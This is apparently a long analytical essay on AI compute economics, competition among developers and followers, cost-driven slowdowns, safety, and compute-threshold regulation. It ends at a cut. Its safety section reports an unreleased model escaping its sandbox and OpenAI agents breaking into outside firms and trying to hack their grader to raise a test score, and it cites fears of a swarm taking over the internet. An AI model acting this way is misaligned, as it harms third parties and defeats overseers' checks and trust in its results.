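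So methods would probably improve more slowly than the flat-budget table implies, but faster than the proportional model implies. Experiments that need little compute would keep producing useful ideas for some time. Slower growth in compute would most likely hold back methods that researchers can discover or use only at a scale nobody has tried before.

### AI that does the research

In 2026 evidence began to appear on the feedback loop that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker left out. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on training compute, staffing, benchmark scores and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models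 About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI assistance.

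Combining this with the estimate from Ho and colleagues gives a rough split between methods and compute. Of the old yearly gain of 0.55 units, methods contributed about 0.3 and growing compute the other 0.25. If the total doubled to 1.1 and compute still contributed 0.25, methods now contribute 0.85, more than the old total. A developer that kept up this rate of discovery could freeze its training compute and still progress faster than the field did before 2025. If the true speed-up is only 1.3 times, methods contribute about 0.47, and a developer that froze its compute would progress somewhat more slowly than the old pace.

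But Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year, and that spending paid for the chips that ran the AI systems doing its research. METR's result shows that methods improved faster while compute was growing rapidly, but it does not show that they would do so without that growth.

The acceleration itself is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. METR also found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions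 to the most important parts of model training.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. Anthropic's capability growth roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because large-scale reinforcement learning reached the company a year after it reached OpenAI, rather than because of AI agents. OpenAI's growth had roughly doubled in 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared, and nobody attributed that to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. If this explanation is right, each company had a single jump, and there is no reason to expect another.

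That could well explain part of it, and METR thinks that factors other than AI influenced the change in late 2025. But it doesn't explain everything, because reinforcement learning hardly affects pretraining loss, and the loss of Anthropic's internal models fell quickly in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could show one jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) The newer internal models are harder to explain that way. Some acceleration looks real, and AI is probably part of the cause, but a year of data from one company can't show whether each round of improvement will be bigger than the last.

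### A recipe and a factory

A chipmaker could improve its yields and designs without building a new fab. But the main improvement, smaller transistors, came only with a new node, which required new machines in a more expensive building. A manufacturer that stopped paying for new nodes stayed at its current one, because no discovery elsewhere in the industry could turn its existing fabs into 3 nm ones.

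A better training method is mostly information, so a developer can use it on chips it already owns, sometimes within days of learning about it. The data centre that trained last year's model can train a better one this year. When money is short, this is the most important difference between AI and chipmaking. According to Kaplan, better methods are why Anthropic could reach the frontier in 2026 with fairly small training runs.

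Chipmaking has had a similar feedback loop, but it never overcame the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and each generation of processors made the design software for the next one faster. Research effort still had to keep rising to maintain the pace of Moore's law. AI systems can do far more of a researcher's job than design software could, so their feedback loop should be stronger, but it still has to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

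## How many developers can stay at the frontier

When IBM left chip manufacturing, it had to pay GlobalFoundries to take its fabs. An AI developer that gives up can do better, because its most expensive equipment is useful to its rivals. Elon Musk's xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and by June it was renting out a huge amount of chip capacity to Anthropic and Google. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, compares xAI to a company that owns property and earns its income from rent. Anthropic badly needed the capacity and had already restricted its subscribers' use at peak hours.

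The money that goes into a model is much harder to recover. Once a better or cheaper model exists, few customers will pay much for the old one, even though it still works. Failed experiments leave nothing of value except what the staff learned from them.

Renting computing makes it easier for a developer to enter the business than buying chips does, but it can make it harder to leave. Suppose a developer buys $8 billion of chips, spends $2 billion on research and leaves the business after a year. If the chips have kept 72% of their price, as the standard estimate of training costs assumes, it can sell them for about $5.8 billion and loses $4.2 billion. Another developer rents the same computing for $2.5 billion a year, on a five-year contract it can't cancel. If it leaves after a year, it still owes $10 billion and has to find someone to take over the computing.

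AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing contracts at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion, counting the maximum value where a contract has a cap. About $442 billion of Anthropic's total is non-cancelable, equal to six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can end its minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract, but not at will. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

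### Why costs favour a few large developers

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes rising training costs as a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model is a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use adds a smaller one, and each answer costs little. As training costs rise, a market of a given size therefore supports fewer developers. But Korinek and Vipra also expected the market to grow, and they could not tell whether it would grow faster than training costs.

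Current revenue gives a rough idea of how many developers customer spending could support. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 billion a year. Suppose half of that is left after the cost of serving customers, and each developer must spend $20 billion a year on research and training to stay at the frontier. That $54 billion would support fewer than three developers. If revenue doubled and research costs stayed the same, it would support five. If both doubled, the number would not change. The inputs are guesses, and Google and Meta can also fund AI from their other businesses, so the true number could be higher.

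Companies that already have customers benefit from users' habits and data. Korinek and Vipra expect many users to stay with the product they know. Users also generate training data, though Korinek and Vipra don't consider it the main source of better models. That data may matter more now. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests closed developers could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could also let one company leave the others behind, however much they spend.

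Access to chips is another advantage. In 2025 Kshirsagar saw the industry dividing into coalitions, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Among smaller developers, Mistral had partnered with Microsoft and Cohere with Oracle. Kshirsagar thought joining a coalition was becoming necessary for survival. The coalitions have since loosened, because OpenAI and Anthropic now each buy from several cloud companies. A newcomer would still have to compete with two customers that hold 89% of the contract value AIStockWire tracks. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic arranged most of its supply very recently, so a newcomer could catch up if its revenue grew fast enough.

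tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, uses chipmaking as the model for what comes next. The post, written when GPT-4.5 was new, starts from a cost of $63 million for GPT-4 and assumes that a frontier model in 2028 will cost 300 times as much, or $19 billion. If a training run takes three months and a data centre lasts four years, the data centre costs sixteen times as much as the run, or $304 billion. Cheaper construction might halve that to $152 billion, which would still have taken all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow. tmychow concludes that if scaling continues to pay off, the technology companies can keep only a few developers going, and most investments in the others will be worth nothing.

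The industry now looks able to afford more developers than these numbers imply. If the cost of a frontier training run grows 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it will reach about $4 billion in mid-2028, roughly a fifth of tmychow's figure. The five largest American cloud companies were also on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, though part of that depends on lenders.

tmychow's evidence about customers also points both ways. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, half of the models that reached the top five stayed there for three weeks or less. tmychow takes this to mean that customers follow performance, and that performance depends on spending. But it also means that a newcomer with a better model can win those customers within weeks.

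### How quickly followers catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best evidence against lasting concentration. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

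| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Three months is at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can't tune their models to private tests, so the longer figure is probably a better guide to the lag on unfamiliar work. Raschka also points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

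It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it falling from almost ten months around December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026, but in the 17-benchmark comparison the gap was smallest in January 2025. Neither source supports the idea that rising costs have shut followers out.

Followers have also needed surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4, released half a year earlier, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Grok 4 scored 147.4, which is too close to say which model is better. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the model may have been inefficient for its time. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong to make the difference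 in compute unimportant.

A follower can save compute by training on a leader's outputs. It gives problems to the leader's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, which takes much less compute than finding good answers by trial and error. This works only with models the follower can use, so a leader can slow its followers by keeping its best model private, but then it can't sell that model.

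Prices fall quickly as competitors approach the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. In the slowest of the estimates used in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen ninefold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10 today will cost about $5.70 in 93 days and $1.10 in a year.

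This is good for customers, but it makes advancing the frontier harder to pay for. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above running costs while it is the best available, but almost nothing after others match it. The developer breaks even with a three-month lead and loses $1 billion with a two-month lead. Fast followers could therefore increase the number of companies near the frontier while reducing the number that can afford to advance it. So far, leaders have avoided the worst of this because, as Interconnects observes, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in one quarter despite cheaper alternatives.

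### The argument that cheap models inherit the earth

Gundlach and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that even a developer whose budget never grows, a "meek" one in their terms, will eventually come close to the frontier. They start from a scaling law for pretraining loss:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

In the formula, C is effective compute and 1.7 is the floor. The table applies the formula to two developers that both start with $1,000. Better chips multiply both developers' effective compute by 1.4 a year, and better methods multiply it by another 2.8. The follower's spending stays flat, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold.

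| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years, then shrinks because the leader is near the floor and has little left to gain. With the smaller exponent from older scaling laws, the gap widens for about ten years before it shrinks. If the leader's budget stopped growing after year five, the gap in year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09, so a ceiling on spending would help the follower somewhat.

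The argument assumes that both developers train on the same kind of text and get every improvement in methods, and that loss measures what customers want. Leading developers keep many methods secret, so the follower's efficiency may grow more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether the result holds for reinforcement learning and model-generated training data, which can teach skills beyond predicting human text. They also noted that a small difference in skill can decide who wins a contest.

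A follow-up by some of the same researchers limits the claim considerably. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that followers always catch up in the long run on measures with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On measures without a limit, they usually don't. The same two models can even converge on one measure and diverge on another. If a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it, the longest task that a model completes half the time is roughly

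number of steps = 0.69 / error rate per step

Suppose the follower makes mistakes in 1% of steps and the leader in 0.5%. The follower can complete tasks of about 69 steps, and the leader about 139. Later, the follower's error rate falls to 0.1% and the leader's to 0.02%. The difference in error rates has shrunk from 0.5 percentage points to 0.08, but the follower can now complete tasks of about 690 steps and the leader about 3,500.

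Ho and colleagues' capability scale also has no upper limit. It rises with the logarithm of compute, so a leader that keeps increasing its spending would pull further ahead every year. If costs forced its spending to stop growing, the gap would stay the same size.

Which measure matters depends on the customer. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so nobody needs a more expensive machine for that. A company that wants an AI to run a project for a month, or to outwit a rival's AI, may keep paying for the best one available. The number of frontier developers depends on how much demand there is for the best AI, which Fogelson and colleagues expect to differ from field to field.

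### Who is left at the end of 2026

In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the top four developers. Based on the models' ratings, users would prefer the best one to the second best only 55% of the time. xAI had joined the group 17 months after being founded, which showed that a newcomer with enough money could still reach the frontier.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still lead two years later. Meta has come close, as its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026, when OpenAI's best model in the index scored 159.4. The strongest open-weight developers are mostly Chinese, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

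| Developer | Models | Where it gets its computing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Claude | Rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX |
| Google | Gemini | Mostly its own; rents some from SpaceX |
| Meta | Muse, Llama | Mostly its own; buys some from the neocloud Nebius |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Grok | Its own; rents capacity to rivals |
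| Amazon | Ergo | Its own |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Its own |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Too little to meet demand; others can host its models |

Several smaller developers stopped competing at the frontier in 2024 without going bankrupt. Microsoft hired Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising investment needed to stay competitive played an important part in all three. These deals show that a developer's knowledge has some resale value even when its model doesn't. Google had already combined its two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023.

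The companies that left were mostly start-ups that had never led the field. The leading group has lost at most one member, xAI, and only if it becomes a company that mainly rents out its computing capacity. That is a small change for two years in which developers' spending on computing rose severalfold. It may be too early to see the effect of costs, though, because investors are still covering losses that a chipmaker would have had to stop.

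### Model designers and computing suppliers

AI could divide as chipmaking did into fabless firms and foundries, with some companies designing models and others supplying computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of theirs. Global Data Center Hub's *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (2026) explains that the power, building, machines and cables of one data centre can each belong to a different company. Companies with their own models are becoming suppliers too. Besides xAI's rentals, Meta and Anthropic were reportedly in talks about a data-centre lease, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026).

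But TSMC doesn't compete with its customers, whereas most suppliers of AI computing also train models. For example, Anthropic rents computing from Google, which could serve its own products first in a shortage. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use its position against OpenAI once Microsoft had competing models. Buying from several suppliers reduces this danger. Oracle and CoreWeave are more like TSMC because they don't compete at the frontier.

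AI developers and their cloud providers also share risk differently from fabless firms and foundries. A foundry pools orders from many customers, but according to AIStockWire, all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in AI computing contracts comes from OpenAI. If OpenAI can't pay, Oracle has no equally large customer to replace it. A fabless firm mostly pays for the wafers it orders, whereas Anthropic has promised to pay for computing capacity years ahead, whether or not it uses it. Renting has spared developers the cost of building data centres, but their contracts still commit them to much of the fixed cost.

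AI developers can change suppliers more easily than chip designers can, though. A chip designed for one foundry's process needs expensive redesign before another foundry can make it, while a trained model can run in any data centre with suitable chips. Developers also hold most of the knowledge needed to train a model, whereas much of the knowledge needed to make a chip belongs to the foundry. A computing supplier should therefore find it harder than TSMC did to become indispensable through skill alone, though a chip shortage can temporarily give it the same power.

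Open-weight developers come closest to the fabless arrangement. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how releasing the weights could let other companies run the model on their own machines. But Moonshot may earn nothing when another company hosts its model, whereas Nvidia earns money on every chip that TSMC makes for it. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) discusses licences that require hosts to share their revenue. Such a licence could help pay for the next model, but it would also make the current one less attractive to host.

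## Whether a slowdown forced by cost would make AI safer

Slower progress would give people more time to prepare for more capable AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing down on purpose. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. Outside evaluators would have longer to examine models, and legislators and the public longer to decide how to use them. OpenAI's Sam Altman similarly said that society needs time to "harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

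In 2023, Amodei didn't think a pause made sense. Models then could do little to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought the models were capable enough to learn from. An extra year would therefore help safety research more at some times than at others.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the value of time into a formula:

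danger per month = (danger from use + danger per step × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A model in use creates some danger every month, and each step up in capability adds more. In the main example, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. Slower progress allows more safety knowledge to build up before each level arrives, but it also adds months of exposure at each level. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only increase exposure.

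In the example, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This takeoff takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and treats them as illustrations, not estimates.

### What gets cut when money is short

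Safety research, capability research and paying customers all use the same chips. A developer short of money would try to keep its customers, so safety research would have to compete with capability research for the chips those customers didn't use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving computing from customers to safety early in the takeoff could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers would get 11.5% less service during the takeoff, which a company that needs revenue is unlikely to accept.

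In both papers, half of normal safety learning requires no dedicated computing. A developer that cut its safety computing to zero would still learn at half the old rate, but the takeoff would have to last 36 months instead of 18 for it to learn as much. If it cut safety computing by three quarters, it would learn at 75% of the old rate, and the takeoff would have to last 24 months.

OpenAI's choices in 2026 suggest what a company under commercial pressure cuts. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) reported in July that the company had downgraded or closed exploratory projects in video, hardware and science to concentrate on products and business customers. OpenAI also merged its safety and research organisations as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic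 risks, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In August, by contrast, OpenAI paused some frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83% of the old capacity for other work, so a company short of chips would be tempted to monitor less.

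This is weak evidence about a real shortage, because OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly and investors were still covering its losses. Merging safety with research might even have helped safety staff influence how the company trains models. But the cuts to exploratory projects suggest that work is vulnerable when it takes a long time to produce results, as much alignment research does.

Smaller safety budgets don't necessarily mean more danger, because capability budgets would shrink too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled competing developers that divide their computing between safety and performance. In a simplified form:

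odds of avoiding disaster ∝ (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

performance ∝ (performance compute)^β

The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster; if θ is 2, it cuts them to a quarter. The researchers found that raising the price of computing makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. The table shows what happens if α and β are both 0.5 and a developer cuts both kinds of computing by three quarters.

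| θ | Odds of avoiding disaster | Chance of avoiding disaster, starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fall by 29% | 68% |
| 1 | Unchanged | 75% |
| 2 | Double | 86% |

Expensive computing can make AI safer even if it shrinks safety budgets, provided danger rises steeply with capability. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI systems. The model keeps the number of developers fixed, although rising costs would probably push some of them out.

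### Whether progress would resume in a jump

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or methods that would allow a sudden jump in capability once a limit is lifted. If developers stopped training for a year but kept buying chips, they could train a much larger model when they resumed. Several years' worth of surprises might then occur within months, and tests designed for the previous generation might miss them.

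Gan's racing model can show how large the effect might be. The table applies it to four versions of the takeoff's first year, assuming that installed computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power it uses.

| First year of the takeoff | Takeoff complete after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 18 months | None |
| Capability research stops, but chips keep accumulating | 23 months | 5 months |
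| Research continues, but the stock of chips doesn't grow | 25 months | 7 months |
| As above, but developers then buy all the missing chips at once | 20 months | 2 months |

In this model, a year's pause in research delays the last step up in capability by only five months, because developers restart with four times as many chips and finish in 11 months instead of 18. The pause still reduces the danger at each level of capability by between 36% and 64%, because safety researchers have an extra 12 months before the first step and an extra five before the last. But the model assumes that a step is equally dangerous however soon it follows the previous one, which people who worry about overhangs would dispute.

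A shortage of money is less likely to leave a stock of unused chips, because developers can't afford them. Chipmakers would also build fewer fabs, so developers couldn't buy the missing chips when funding returned. The result would probably fall between the last two rows. A seven-month delay, for a total of 25 months, would just make up for cutting safety computing by three quarters, but not for eliminating it.

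A jump is more likely to come from unused methods. Researchers would keep finding ideas in small experiments, but some would need a large run to test or use, and these would accumulate until someone could pay for such a run. OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining in 2026 may have been such a jump. A developer with cash could also move ahead quickly by renting chips left idle by a crash, while its rivals could not advance.

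### Risks that don't depend on the next big model

A developer that can't afford a bigger pretraining run can still improve its models substantially with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o3, and sell its existing models to more people. Some of the most worrying behaviour also has more to do with how models pursue goals than with the size of the pretraining run.

In mid-2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei notes that they also tried to hack their grader. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so more of it could make such cheating more common unless developers catch it in training. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

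Criminals can use existing models for cyberattacks, and employers can use them to replace workers, so these risks would remain even if no new models were trained. If developers responded to high costs by selling old models more widely, they would increase these risks. In Gan's main example, half of the total danger when development continues at full speed comes from having models in use, and half comes from increases in capability. Followers would also keep catching up with the leaders, and some would have weaker safeguards.

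A longer period with the same models would also give security staff time to fix the weaknesses those models can exploit, and let researchers study behaviour that doesn't change every few months.

### A race with fewer teams

Rising costs could also make AI safer by reducing the number of developers in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

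Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ / (e × n)

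risk of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the risk is 80%.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everybody knows all capabilities | Nobody knows, and enmity is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
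| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% |

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows a competitor is close has a reason to take risks. Reducing enmity between teams makes the race much safer. With five teams, halving enmity reduces the risk more than removing two teams does.

More teams can make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

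Gan also finds that the risk is lower with fewer labs in the main example. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. But halving what three labs gain from arriving early lowers the risk to 49%, slightly less than with two labs and the full gain. A funding shortage could increase the gain from being first, because investors with less money might back only the leader.

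*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models only two firms and finds that both may race even when safety can advance almost as fast as capability, though faster safety progress makes caution more likely.

### Who would hold the power

In the extreme case, these models imply that a monopoly is safest. A single team in Armstrong and colleagues' model has no reason to skimp on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster as unlikely as you like, because that developer can win easily and spend the rest of its cheap computing on safety. But both models count only accidents, not what a company or government might do with a powerful AI that works as intended and that nobody else has.

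That omission matters most when there are very few teams, because the biggest safety gain comes where the danger of concentrated power is greatest. In the example where nobody knows any team's capabilities, going from five teams to three reduces the risk of disaster by 13 percentage points, and going from two to one removes the remaining 50.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei or the industry decide how fast AI should advance, since Anthropic is a leading competitor. If costs left only two or three developers, their executives would have even more say. If private lenders stopped lending and only states could pay for the next model, the most capable AI would belong to governments, which already control armies and police forces.

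Slowing down does not have to concentrate power. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. Gan suggests that if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would have less reason to hurry. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Both approaches would require deliberate coordination, whereas rising costs slow the field partly by removing competitors.

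### Six weeks by choice

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (its parameters) from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he still opposed a complete halt to AI development. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from developing and running models to safety and security work. A funding shortage would encourage a company to do nearly the opposite.

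*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the time on later training stages anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, though the staff moves would be a lot of effort just to make a planned break look like a pause.

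The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers this slightly too low. The effect is small because smaller-scale research continues. Amodei expects that research to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all". The two views are compatible, because one model can arrive weeks late while the discoveries that lead to dangerous AI continue at nearly the same pace as before.

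Lifland expects waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones, to have a larger effect than one late training run. They interrupt the feedback loop every time a better model arrives. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If it kept this wait throughout a takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

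A funding shortage could slow progress far more than Anthropic's six weeks. In the earlier example, a year without growth in the stock of chips delayed the end of the takeoff by seven months. That estimate and the one of two to three days come from different models, but the gap is large enough to matter. A shortage could also slow companies without inspectors or an agreement between rivals, because a company can't secretly spend money it doesn't have.

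But nobody would choose when a slump came. It might come years before AI became dangerous, when extra time is worth less, or after developers had bought all the chips they needed. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed. High costs hold back expensive projects, which may not be the dangerous ones, and a cheap new method could let developers avoid those costs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that pacing should be predictable and verifiable, and that companies should use the time to put preventive controls in place. A slump would be hard to predict and would leave less money for those controls.

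A slowdown forced by cost would also affect developers unequally, hurting OpenAI more than Google, for example. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year-long credit shortage in the United States alone could erase their lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simplified AI race tended to take more risks when they fell behind. A developer that lost its funding before its rivals could be tempted to do the same.

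Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. A funding slump might not last that long. Anthropic can extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, but a slump ends when investors expect to make money again, however much safety work remains.

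## What happens to rules that rely on scarce computing power

Governments can't count on a slump to slow AI down, and some have written rules for it. Several of these rules assume that large amounts of computing power are too expensive for most companies to buy. The clearest example is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

Lawmakers had practical reasons for counting operations instead of judging capability. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, but developers roughly decide its compute before training starts. Epoch AI adds that auditors can check the compute afterwards and compare it across companies. By the formula for training costs, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 FLOP about $139 million, so regulators don't have to screen out universities and most start-ups, which never come near either amount.

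### The European and American thresholds

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, or change the threshold.

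California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has the same computing threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

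The federal government has no equivalent. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### How many models will cross

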